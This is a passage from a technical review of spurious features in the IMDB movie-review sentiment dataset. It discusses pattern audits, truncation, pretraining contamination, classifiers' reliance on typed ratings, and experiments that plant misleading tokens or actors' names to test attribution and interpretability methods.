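An audit can also search the reviews for patterns that predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava drew 5,000 training reviews, half from each label, and had a language model propose patterns in the wording without seeing the labels. The model wrote each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any review. They then split the sample and kept only patterns whose link with a label was significant in one part and recurred in the other.

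They selected ten word patterns with a mean odds ratio of 5.14. An odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. If reviews without the pattern were evenly split between the two labels, a ratio of 5.14 would mean that 84% of reviews with the pattern had the associated label.

These correlations are strong, but Ravuru and Srivastava found no sign that BERT relied on them. They had a language model edit reviews to remove each of the eight patterns that occurred often enough to test, while keeping the sentiment. BERT's probability for the associated label fell by 0.67 percentage points on average, and none of the eight changes was statistically significant.

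The result illustrates that a correlation in the data does not establish that a model relies on it. It is much weaker evidence that BERT relies on no spurious patterns in IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava tested one training run of one model, and they describe the patterns as sentiment words. An editor who removes such a word but keeps the sentiment has to express the same opinion in other words. The experiment has little bearing on whether BERT relies on names or genres.

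### Length and formatting

The reviews average 231 words, according to *imdb movie review dataset*, an entry in the data catalogue of TIB, a German research library. The average in tokens is higher because BERT-type models split many words into several tokens, but a 512-token limit affects only the longer reviews. Software for these models normally keeps the beginning of a text and drops the rest, so the classifier never receives the last 188 tokens (27%) of a 700-token review.

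The loss is worse if reviewers put their verdict at the end. Many close with a recommendation or a typed score, but others open with one. A researcher could measure the difference by training one classifier on the first 512 tokens of each review and another on the last 512, then comparing them on long reviews. Some experimenters leave out long texts instead of cutting them. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) sets a maximum length for training examples from a group of datasets that includes IMDB, but the filter seems to have changed only three datasets, and IMDB isn't one of them.

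Truncating a review lowers accuracy if it removes the reviewer's verdict, and it can make a classifier look more or less robust than it is. If an experimenter adds an irrelevant sentence to the end of a long review, the classifier may pass the test only because the sentence lies beyond its input limit. If an experimenter reverses a review's sentiment mainly by editing the last paragraph, the classifier may fail because it received almost the same text twice. Checking that the edit falls within the text the classifier processes prevents both errors.

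The reviews also keep their original HTML formatting, as noted in Baselight's *IMDB Dataset Of 50K Movie Reviews*, a copy of a description from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Most of it is line-break tags, which use up part of a model's token limit. The tags also give a word-counting classifier a rough measure of how many paragraphs a review has, which would be a spurious feature if people who liked a film wrote more or fewer paragraphs than people who didn't. A more practical problem is that if an experimenter compares original reviews that contain the tags with edited ones that don't, part of any difference in accuracy could come from the formatting.

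### Missing scores and old reviews

The dataset leaves out reviews with scores of 5 and 6, so classifiers are more accurate on it than they would be on a real film site. Suppose, for example, that 15% of a site's reviews have these scores and a classifier correctly guesses which side of the middle they fall on 65% of the time. If it gets 95% of the other reviews right, its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 65% = 90.5%.

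The omission of middling scores also hides reliance on spurious features. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier gives a director's name a weight of 0.5. In an enthusiastic review whose weights add up to 4, replacing the name with a neutral one lowers the sum to 3.5 and the probability of "positive" from 98% to 97%. In a lukewarm review whose weights add up to 0.3, the same replacement lowers the sum to −0.2 and the probability from 57% to 45%, so the label changes. The classifier relies on the name equally in both reviews, but a test that counts changed labels detects this only in the second. Because the dataset has fewer lukewarm reviews, classifiers look more robust on it than they would on a full range of opinions.

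The reviews all predate the dataset's release in 2011, and the earliest could date from around July 1998, when the larger IMDb collection mentioned above begins. Training and test reviews come from the same period, so the test set can't measure how well a classifier performs after an actor's reputation changes or a slang word acquires a new meaning. The reviews are also in English, so extending these results to other languages would require further tests.

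### Exposure in pretraining

A large language model may have been pretrained on the test reviews, either from a copy of the dataset or from IMDb's pages, where the reviewer's score appears beside the text. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, write that developers can control exposure to dataset copies more easily than exposure to the original web pages, which is nearly impossible to control. A model that has memorized a review's label can classify the review correctly without working out its sentiment.

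Golchin and Surdeanu tested whether models had been exposed to the IMDB reviews by asking them to complete some. They took ten random reviews from each half of the dataset and gave the model the first part of each with its label. One prompt named the dataset and the half and asked for the exact continuation, while the other asked for a continuation without naming the source. They measured the overlap between the model's text and the real ending with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. GPT-4 and two human experts also looked for matches. They counted a half as exposed if at least one completion was an exact match or at least two were nearly exact.

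| Model (June 2023 version) | Half of IMDB | ROUGE-L, source not named | ROUGE-L, source named | Counted as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training | 0.14 | 0.24 | yes |
| GPT-4 | test | 0.16 | 0.16 | no |
| GPT-3.5 | training | 0.12 | 0.12 | no |
| GPT-3.5 | test | 0.13 | 0.14 | no |

The positive result is convincing, because a model is very unlikely to produce the exact ending of a film review by chance. The negative results are weak evidence. If GPT-4 could reproduce 10% of the test reviews word for word, a sample of ten would contain none of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). GPT-4 would need to reproduce about 26% of the test half for a sample of ten to have a 95% chance of including at least one such review. The two halves also come in the same download, so evidence that GPT-4 had seen one makes it more likely that it had seen the other.

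To validate their rule, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three other datasets, and the model reproduced at least one example from each. This shows that the test detects recent, deliberate training, but a review that appeared only once among billions of web pages in the training data is harder to detect. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) further object to completion tests because some commercial models have filters that block text too close to their training data, and because training on an example can help a model even if it can't reproduce that example.

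The results also apply only to models from 2023, not to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They do not measure how many points exposure adds to a score.

One way to estimate the benefit of exposure is to compare accuracy on exposed and unexposed examples. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) did this for GPT-3 by having it fill in missing words in news articles. GPT-3 got 84% right on 50 examples with near-duplicates in a collection of web text used for pretraining, and 70% on 50 examples without. The difference of seven answers is only suggestive in such small samples, and the copied news articles often contained the missing word. The benefit for sentiment is probably smaller, since a model that already gets about 95% of reviews right can improve little by memorizing them.

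The 173 IMDB reviews with apparently wrong labels could also be used to test whether a prompted model was exposed to the dataset's labels in training. A model that judges only the text should usually agree with the human checkers, so frequent agreement with the wrong labels would suggest exposure, though some of those labels may be right and the checkers mistaken.

If a model has memorised a review and its label, the effect on a robustness test would depend on how the review is edited. When the edit replaces a few words without changing the sentiment, the model can repeat the memorised label and appear more robust than it is. When the edit reverses the sentiment, repeating that label gives the wrong answer. The model then appears insensitive to the change, although it might have classified the edited review correctly if it had not memorised the original.

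Models can also learn from the edited reviews. Balloccu and colleagues examined 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that 90 had used ChatGPT's website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. They rated the share of IMDB test reviews that reached OpenAI this way as low. They rated the share as high for IMDB's contrast sets, the reviews that Gardner and colleagues edited in 2020 to test robustness. These ratings measure only what researchers submitted, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained on it. If it did, later GPT models may have an advantage on the edited reviews that they lack on most of the originals, and comparing their results on the two would make them look more robust than they are.

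## What trained models turn out to rely on

An audit can show that a word correlates with the label, but not that a classifier uses the word. To find out whether it does, researchers train a classifier on the unaltered IMDB reviews, change part of a review, and check whether the prediction changes. The best-documented case is the ratings, such as "7/10", that some reviewers type into their reviews. Classifiers give these ratings a lot of weight, although most predictions stay the same when the rating is changed.

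### Finding a small edit that reverses a prediction

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a program that explains a classifier's prediction by looking for a small, natural-sounding edit that reverses it. If changing "7/10" to "4/10" changes the prediction from positive to negative, the rating was decisive, given the rest of the review.

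MiCE needs two models. The predictor is the classifier under study, in this case a large version of RoBERTa with 95.9% accuracy on the IMDB test reviews. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. The program works in two stages:

1. It trains the editor. For each training review, it calculates how strongly the predictor's output responds to a tiny change in each token. It blanks out the 20% to 55% of tokens with the strongest response and trains the editor to restore them. The editor also receives the review's label, so it learns which words suit a positive review and which suit a negative one.
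2. It searches for an edit. It blanks out the most influential tokens of a test review, gives the editor the opposite label, and runs the predictor on 15 proposed fillings. A binary search over the share of blanked tokens looks for a small share that still reverses the prediction. If nothing works, the program keeps the three most promising versions and edits those again, for up to three rounds.

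MiCE reversed the prediction for all 5,000 test reviews that Ross and colleagues tried, changing 17% to 19% of the words on average. An editor that had skipped the first stage changed 36%. These results don't reveal a fault in the classifier, since a person can also reverse a review's sentiment by rewriting a sixth of it. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, the people changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that the people had changed.

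The smallest edits are more informative. One review praised a film's characters and "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" made the predictor label it negative, though every sentence was still favourable. For the 902 reviews in which MiCE changed at most 5% of the words, Ross and colleagues compared how often it removed or inserted each word with how often that word occurs in the reviews. When the goal was a negative prediction, the words it removed most often relative to their frequency were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". When the goal was a positive prediction, "4/10" came first, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible".

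MiCE exposes a predictor's reliance on ratings because it searches for small edits that change the prediction. An enthusiastic review usually expresses its opinion in many places, and the editor has to change several of them. A rating states the whole verdict in one word, so if the predictor gives it enough weight, changing the rating is the smallest edit that works.

MiCE gives a poor estimate of how often ratings affect predictions. The 902 reviews, 18% of the sample, were selected because their predictions were easy to reverse. The editor had also learned from the IMDB labels that low ratings go with negative reviews, so it was likely to propose a low rating. Ross and colleagues suggest that the predictor may ignore the rest of a review that contains a score. Their example is consistent with this, but estimating how often it happens requires changing ratings in reviews that were not selected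 for being easy to reverse.

### How common ratings are and how to detect them

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, searched the dataset for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and found them in at least 12% of the 50,000 reviews. They report that these ratings are spread evenly across the training and test halves and across the two labels. However, in a sample of 2,500 test reviews that their BERT classifier had labelled negative, only 245 (9.8%) contained a rating. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so ratings may be slightly less common in negative reviews.

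Because ratings occur under both labels, the number in a rating predicts the label, but the mere presence of a rating barely does. Statistics that link single words to labels, such as pointwise mutual information (PMI), capture this poorly. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a word's PMI with the negative label is log(2*p*), where *p* is the share of reviews containing the word that are negative. If 90% of reviews containing "terrible" were negative, its PMI would be 0.59. If 60% of reviews containing "3" were negative, its PMI would be 0.18, and "3" would rank far below hundreds of opinion words.

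The number "3" scores low because it also occurs in positive reviews, for instance in the title of a sequel. "10" also scores low because it is part of both "1/10" and "10/10". This is partly because BERT's tokenizer splits "3/10" into "3", "/" and "10". A program that treated "3/10" as one word would find a strong link with negative labels.

Ebert and colleagues grouped reviews by the words that most influenced the classifier. They used an attribution method, which scores how much each token contributed to a prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring words in each of the 2,500 reviews. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the reviews into five groups with similar top words. Four groups had top words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". The top words in the remaining group, about 5% of the reviews, were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

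In that group, 98% of reviews contained a rating (precision), and the group included 50% of all reviews with ratings (recall). When Ebert and colleagues clustered the same reviews by PMI, the best group had a precision of 12%, hardly better than the 9.8% expected from picking reviews at random. They found a similar pattern for ratings of 7 to 10 among reviews that BERT had labelled positive.

Most of the reviews with ratings that fell outside the group had at most one digit among their top five words. If the attribution scores are accurate, BERT gave the rating little weight in those reviews. The method also ignores word order, position and length, so it could not detect a classifier that relied on, say, the last sentence.

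Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared several detection methods on 100 test reviews that all contained a rating. They counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among each method's top five tokens. Two common attribution methods succeeded for 64 and 78 of the reviews, and the best method succeeded for 99. The best method ranked the training reviews by similarity to each test review, then looked for words that distinguished the most similar from the least similar.

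By contrast, only one of the five tokens with the highest PMI was a number. The *z* statistic of Gardner and colleagues ranked no numbers in its top five, but some in its top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the attribution methods, because these were applied to a test set made up entirely of reviews with ratings. Only a researcher who already suspected ratings would have assembled such a test set.

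### Changing and removing ratings

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also edited the ratings in those 100 reviews and recorded how many predictions changed. Their classifier was a BERT model trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews. The ranges in the table are calculated from the sample size and account only for random variation in which 100 reviews were picked.

| Edit | Result for a positive review with "8/10" | Predictions changed | Approximate 95% range |
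|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rating | no rating | 9% | 5–16% |
| Replace the rating *r* with 10 − *r* | "2/10" | 34% | 25–44% |
| Replace it with the opposite extreme | "1/10" | 38% | 29–48% |

Changing the rating, a single number, reversed about a third of BERT's predictions, which is direct evidence that the model relies on it. BERT usually uses more than the rating, though, because 62% of predictions stayed the same even when the rating was switched to the opposite extreme. The experiment did not include a control that changed some other word. However, in a separate test on tweets, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that hiding a random word changed 1.8% of predictions. That figure should be lower for long reviews, so chance cannot explain the result.

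The formula 10 − *r* turns a 4 into a 6, a middling score that the dataset leaves out, and a 10 into a 0, which is not a possible score on IMDb. Using 11 − *r* would have avoided both problems, but they probably matter little, because the opposite extremes gave a similar result.

More importantly, the original label may no longer apply after the rating is inverted. If a review praises a film for three paragraphs and then ends with "2/10", some readers would assume a typing error, some would suspect sarcasm, and others would believe the number. But a typed rating presumably almost always matches the star score behind the label, so a real review ending in "2/10" would nearly always be labeled negative, whatever else it said.

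A classifier may therefore be right to change its prediction when the rating is inverted. The 34% and 38% measure how much weight BERT gives to the rating compared with the rest of the text, and are not error rates.

Removing the rating is a fairer test of robustness, because the rest of the review usually makes the opinion clear. Even then, some changed predictions may not show a lack of robustness. If a reviewer lists as many faults as merits and then types "7/10", a person would also have to guess the opinion without the rating.

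### How much accuracy depends on ratings

If 12% of the test reviews contain a rating, and removing it changes 9% of a BERT classifier's predictions for those reviews, as in the small sample, then removing every rating would change roughly 0.12 × 0.09 = 1.08% of all predictions, or about 270 of 25,000.

If every change turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by 1.1 percentage points. If one change in five corrected a mistake instead, it would fall by 0.65 points. Because of sampling error alone, the largest possible fall could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9 points. The true share of reviews with ratings could also be higher than the 12% that Ebert and colleagues give as a minimum.

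The estimate applies to a classifier trained on reviews with ratings and tested on reviews without them. A classifier trained on reviews without ratings would learn more from the prose and should lose less accuracy. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only 5,000 training reviews, and training on the usual 25,000 might also reduce a classifier's dependence on ratings.

Ratings written in the reviews explain very little of why classifiers score above 90% on IMDB. They could still affect comparisons between classifiers, since their estimated effect of one point is close to the 1.4-point gap that Valdes Gonzalez measured between BERT and RoBERTa. Researchers could measure the effect directly by deleting the ratings from all the test reviews and scoring the same classifier again.

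Replacing every rating with one at the opposite extreme would change more predictions, about 0.12 × 0.38 = 4.6%. But no realistic collection of reviews has ratings that contradict the text. A classifier is much more likely to be used on text with no ratings, where the smaller estimate applies.

### Testing patterns proposed by a language model

Ross and colleagues began to suspect ratings after reading some of MiCE's edits. UNMASK, the program with which Ravuru and Srivastava searched the IMDB reviews for correlations, automates both the suspicion and the test:

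1. GPT-4o proposes up to five patterns for each batch of 40 reviews, written as one-line Python tests.
2. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each test matches its description. GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. The program discards patterns without a repeatable link to a label. It ranks the rest by the strength of the link, how many reviews they cover and how often they point to the right label, and keeps ten.
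4. It then looks at reviews that contain a pattern but have the opposite label to the one the pattern predicts. A pattern passes if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often for these reviews than for reviews without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of reviews. The program runs the Python test again to confirm the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without knowing the original one.
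6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. It counts the pattern as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

All ten IMDB patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible". Reviews that matched a pattern had the associated label 81% of the time on average (range 75% to 84%). One pattern was supposed to require "favorite" together with a negative word such as "no", but the code also matches "no" inside words like "know" and "another", so nearly every review containing "favorite" would match.

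For the eight patterns that reached the editing stage, the fall averaged 0.67 points, far below the threshold of 3. The procedure can detect reliance on other kinds of patterns. For BERT trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, it counted nine of ten patterns as exploited.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to make BERT rely less on the eight IMDB patterns. They retrained its final layer on reviews in which each pattern was equally common under both labels, and accuracy went from 92.07% to 91.85%. A second method, meant to make BERT less likely to learn the patterns, trained it alongside a small model that received only the patterns, and accuracy was 92.04%. On data from other sources, retraining the final layer raised accuracy from 87.84% to 88.99% for SST-2 sentences but lowered it from 78.95% to 75.28% for tweets.

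### Why the opinion words showed no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava write that models "have learned to ignore" the correlations. Their experiment does not establish that BERT ignores words like "terrible" and "excellent", and it would be surprising if BERT could label 92% of film reviews correctly while doing so.

The edits may have exchanged one opinion word for another. The instructions tell GPT-4o not to swap in a synonym, but the automatic checks only confirm that the listed words are gone and that the label still fits. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" would pass both. If many edits did this, BERT's probability would hardly change, however much BERT relied on such words. A human reviewer checked 100 of the program's edits and judged that 94 had kept their labels, but none of those came from IMDB.

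Even a faithful edit might have little effect, because a typical review contains many other expressions of the same opinion. BERT's confidence also makes any remaining effect look smaller. If BERT gives a review a 99% chance of being negative (odds of 99 to 1), the edit would have to cut those odds to about a quarter of their original value to reach the 3-point threshold.

Two other results from the same study suggest that the patterns do matter to BERT. All eight patterns had passed step 4, so BERT made more errors in the expected direction when these words appeared in reviews with the opposite label. This is only suggestive, since a positive review containing "worst" may simply be harder to classify. Ravuru and Srivastava also mathematically erased information about the eight patterns from BERT's internal representation of each review, and accuracy dropped to 72.22%. They attribute the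 drop to a general loss of sentiment information. If so, BERT represents these words as part of the overall sentiment, and removing one word at a time is a poor way to measure its reliance on them.

The null result is compatible with the strong effect of ratings because an editor can replace "terrible" with another way of expressing the same opinion, but removing "3/10" deletes evidence that the prose may not supply as clearly. UNMASK would probably have counted ratings as exploited if it had tested them. If removing the rating changes 9% of predictions, and each change lowers the probability of the original label by about 50 percentage points, the average fall is at least 4.5 points.

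UNMASK's final list contains no pattern for ratings. A test for ratings in general would fail at step 3, because ratings are about equally common under both labels. A test for low ratings only would almost certainly pass and rank near the top under the program's formula. So probably either GPT-4o never proposed a low-rating pattern or step 2 discarded it. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid patterns that are essential to the task and may have counted ratings among them, although it proposed opinion words under the same instructions. Because the search missed the best-documented shortcut, finding no exploited patterns is weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts.

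### Estimating the effect of single words

Wang and Culotta separate words like "terrible" from words that merely accompany an opinion without editing any text. They estimate a word's effect by comparing existing sentences. Their data were the 10,662 single sentences from the Pang-Lee data, not the IMDB dataset.

They began with the 366 words to which a bag-of-words classifier gave the largest weights. For each sentence *s* containing a word *w*, they removed the word and searched for the most similar context in a sentence *s\** without it. To measure similarity, they used BERT's representation of the five words on either side. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of *w* is the average difference in label over its *N* matched pairs:

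τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s\*)

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", came from a negative one. That pair adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive sentence with "under the direction of kevin", so that pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg". A word with an effect near zero is probably spurious.

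In practice the closest match is often not very close, and a spurious word and a genuine one can have nearly the same estimated effect. Wang and Culotta noticed that genuine words tended to have closer matches. They therefore trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine, using each word's estimated effect, match quality and original weight. People provided the training labels, judging 90 words spurious and 174 genuine.

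Given one spurious and one genuine word chosen at random, this word classifier ranks them correctly 77.6% of the time, or 74.1% when it is trained on words from Amazon book reviews instead. That is useful for listing words that may be spurious, but a person would have to check the list.

The estimates describe how labels differ between sentences, not what the sentiment classifier relies on. Wang and Culotta tested whether it relies on suspect words by removing them from its vocabulary. Its performance rose by up to 20% on sentences where a suspect word points to the wrong label, and fell by about as much on sentences where the word points to the right one. The classifier had therefore been relying on these words. Removing them made it worse overall because the sentences where they point to the right label were more common.

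The matching method would need changes to work on the IMDB dataset, because ten words of context are only about 4% of an average review. Two reviews could contain nearly identical phrases about Spielberg but have different labels because of the rest of their text, and the method would wrongly attribute that difference to his name.

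## Experiments that plant a misleading feature

Researchers who study natural features don't know in advance which ones a classifier relies on. UNMASK's search, for example, missed typed ratings, and the omission was only noticeable because other researchers had already studied them. Some experimenters avoid this problem by planting a feature in the data. Because they know what they planted, they can measure how much a classifier relies on it, how strongly it must be linked to the label before the classifier uses it, and whether a detection method finds it.

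### How to plant a feature

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a feature that doesn't bear on the reviewer's opinion, such as an actor's name.
2. Insert it into some of the training reviews. The experimenter sets its frequency (the share of training reviews that contain it) and its purity (the share of those reviews that have the associated label).
3. Train a classifier on the altered reviews.
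4. Break the link at test time by inserting the feature equally often into positive and negative reviews.
5. Compare the predictions for the same reviews with and without the feature.

Suppose an experimenter inserts the name "Ann Weaver" into 500 of the 25,000 training reviews, 450 of them positive and 50 negative. The name's frequency is 2% and its purity is 90%. The experimenter then tests the classifier on 1,000 other reviews, once with "Ann Weaver" and once with a name that never occurred in training.

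| Test reviews | Correct with the neutral name | Correct with "Ann Weaver" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 positive | 475 (95%) | 490 (98%) | +3 points |
| 500 negative | 470 (94%) | 400 (80%) | −14 points |
| All 1,000 | 945 (94.5%) | 890 (89%) | −5.5 points |

The overall drop of 5.5 points understates the classifier's reliance on the name, because the name also corrects some mistakes on positive reviews. At least 85 predictions changed, 15 in the first row and 70 in the second. A second classifier, trained on the unaltered reviews, serves as a control. If its accuracy on the negative reviews also falls by a point when the name appears, planting the name in the training data explains only 13 of the 14 points.

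The training data justify some reliance on the name. Reviews with the name are positive nine times as often as negative, so the name multiplies the odds of a positive label by 9. A classifier that weighted the evidence correctly would switch to "positive" only if the rest of the text gave that label at least a 10% chance. If the name also changes predictions for clearly negative reviews, the classifier gives it more weight than the data justify.

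*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants writing styles and concepts, as well as words, in three other datasets, including Yelp reviews. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly each planted feature is linked to a label.

### Testing attribution methods with artificial tokens

Attribution methods often disagree about which words matter. In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in its sentence, and two others gave it the lowest. To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted tokens that decide the label and checked which methods ranked those tokens first.

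They added new tokens to the vocabulary, so no natural review contained them, and tested three rules:

- **Single token:** a review containing #0 gets one label, and a review containing #1 gets the other.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 decide the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

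The last two rules imitate typed ratings, in which "3" means little without "/10" after it. Bastings and colleagues copied randomly chosen reviews, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set each label by the rule, regardless of the reviewer's opinion. These copies made the dataset 20% larger, so about one example in six followed the rule. For the rules that need several tokens, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so a lone #0 did not indicate the label.

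Tests confirmed that the classifiers used the rules. On test sets in which every example followed a rule, BERT and an LSTM both scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same sets, because the text was unrelated to the new labels. On ordinary IMDB reviews, planting the tokens lowered BERT's accuracy by only 0.2 points on average and didn't affect the LSTM's, so an ordinary test score would not have revealed the fault.

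Bastings and colleagues compared four types of attribution method:

- The gradient method measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to tiny changes in the list of numbers that represents a token. This gives one value for each number in the list. The experimenter combines them into a score by taking either their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) or their average.
- Gradient times input multiplies each of these values by the corresponding number in the list and adds up the products.
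- Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many steps between a blank input and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.
- LIME hides random sets of words, records the predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them.

The table gives each method's precision on IMDB, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. Precision covers the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from one of the better settings.

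| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
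| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT but found only about half of the planted tokens in the LSTM's two-token rules. Success on the single-token rule did not reliably predict success on the others. For the LSTM, gradient times input scored 1.00 on the single-token rule but 0.35 when the rule required context.

Small choices in a method's setup also affect the results. Averaging the gradient values instead of taking the length of the gradient vector reduced single-token precision for BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, presumably because positive and negative values cancel out. Bastings and colleagues blame such choices for an earlier result by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which attribution methods found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time.

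Most methods did worse on longer texts. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as SST-2 sentences, which average 20 tokens. For BERT and the token-in-context rule, precision fell from 0.99 on SST-2 to 0.87 on IMDB for gradient length, and from 0.88 to 0.77 for LIME. LIME also needs more partly hidden copies of each text when reviews are long. With 100 copies, its precision for BERT with ordered pairs was 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.44 on IMDB. With 3,000 copies, it rose to 0.77 and 0.71.

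Text length is not the only factor, however. With BERT, integrated gradients found the planted single tokens more often on IMDB (0.99) than on SST-2 (0.71), even though IMDB's texts are longer. All these figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may not be repeatable.

### Relabelling reviews by their adjectives

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, used ordinary opinion words instead of artificial tokens. They wanted to know whether they could detect a network's reliance on a simple rule from its internal activity, without a special test set.

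They selected IMDB reviews containing at least one of five positive adjectives ("good", "great", "wonderful", "excellent", "best") or five negative ones ("bad", "terrible", "awful", "poor", "negative"). They left out reviews with adjectives from both lists, which left about 6,000. In 67% of these, the label already matched the adjective. They then changed the labels of the other 33% in steps, controlled by a setting α. If the steps are even, the share of reviews that fit the rule is as follows:

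| α | Share of reviews that fit the rule | Labels changed, out of about 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 500 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 92% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 100% | 2,000 |

The starting figure of 67% means that guessing the label from the adjective would be wrong a third of the time, even in reviews selected for one-sided adjectives. Reviewers write "not good", for example, or praise an actor in a film they disliked.

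Bansal and colleagues trained DistilBERT on each version and calculated two measures from its neurons, the individual numbers that each layer computes. The first measure, entropy, describes how varied a neuron's values are across reviews. They divided the range of values into bins, usually 100, and calculated

H = Σ p_j log(1/p_j)

where p_j is the share of reviews whose value falls in bin *j*. With natural logarithms, a neuron that splits the reviews evenly between two bins has an entropy of 0.69, and one that spreads them evenly over 100 bins has an entropy of 4.6. The second measure, mutual information, is how much the value of one neuron reveals about the value of another.

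They expected a network that relies on a simple rule to have low entropy and high mutual information, because many neurons would carry the same simple signal. As α rose, accuracy fell on validation reviews that did not follow the planted rule. As predicted, entropy in the last two layers also fell, most sharply at α = 1, and mutual information between neurons increased. The early layers changed little.

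Changing the labels also makes some of them false, which could itself affect the network. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues shuffled IMDB labels at random. Entropy rose and mutual information fell, the opposite of what happened with the adjectives, so false labels alone probably don't explain the adjective result.

The measures also ranked the networks in nearly the same order as validation accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for each measure. There were five networks, one for each value of α, so nine of the ten pairs were in the same order. A random ranking would do at least this well about 4% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

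The measures are also hard to use on a single classifier. Networks of different sizes have different normal ranges, so a low entropy is meaningful only in comparison with a similar network known to generalize well. Bansal and colleagues add that values vary widely between neurons, which could hide moderate differences in reliance. The measures do not identify the feature that a network relies on, either.

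### Tying actors' names to sentiment

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names, which are closer to the natural features that worry researchers. They used a program to find actors' names in IMDB reviews so they could replace each one with the name of another actor of the same gender. They also cut each review to two sentences around the names. For every classifier, they arbitrarily chose one "Good" actor, whose name they put only in positive training reviews, and one "Bad" actor, whose name they put only in negative ones.

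The classifier was GPT-2, an early language model, trained here to answer "A" for negative reviews and "B" for positive ones. The planted names occurred in roughly 70 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%). The table shows the average accuracy over four training runs on about 10,000 test reviews, each in three versions.

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
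| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 points on negative ones. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every review with a misleading name. Names that occurred in only 0.1% of the training reviews, or about 25 reviews, also had a clear effect. At that frequency, a name with a purity of 80% still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

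Cutting the reviews to two sentences probably makes the effect larger than it would be on full reviews. With the original names, GPT-2 labelled only 77% of the shortened reviews correctly, so many must have contained little evidence of the reviewer's opinion. In such reviews, a name can easily determine GPT-2's label.

Eshuijs and colleagues then used path patching to look for the parts of the network that produced the effect. They ran GPT-2 on a positive review containing the "Bad" actor's name, then on the same review with a random name in its place. They repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this changed the scores for "A" and "B" a lot, the component was involved in the effect.

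The most important components were a few attention heads in the late layers. Attention heads move information from one word's position to another. The head with the largest effect, in layer 11, gave more attention to the planted names than to random ones. Much of the information it moved came from the network's first processing layer. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that early layers retrieve what the network has learned about the name, and that the late heads move this to the final position, where the network predicts the label.

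To check this explanation, they ran the model on reviews with random names and inserted the signals that these components had produced for the "Bad" actor. This reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones, so the components account for much of the effect but not all of it.

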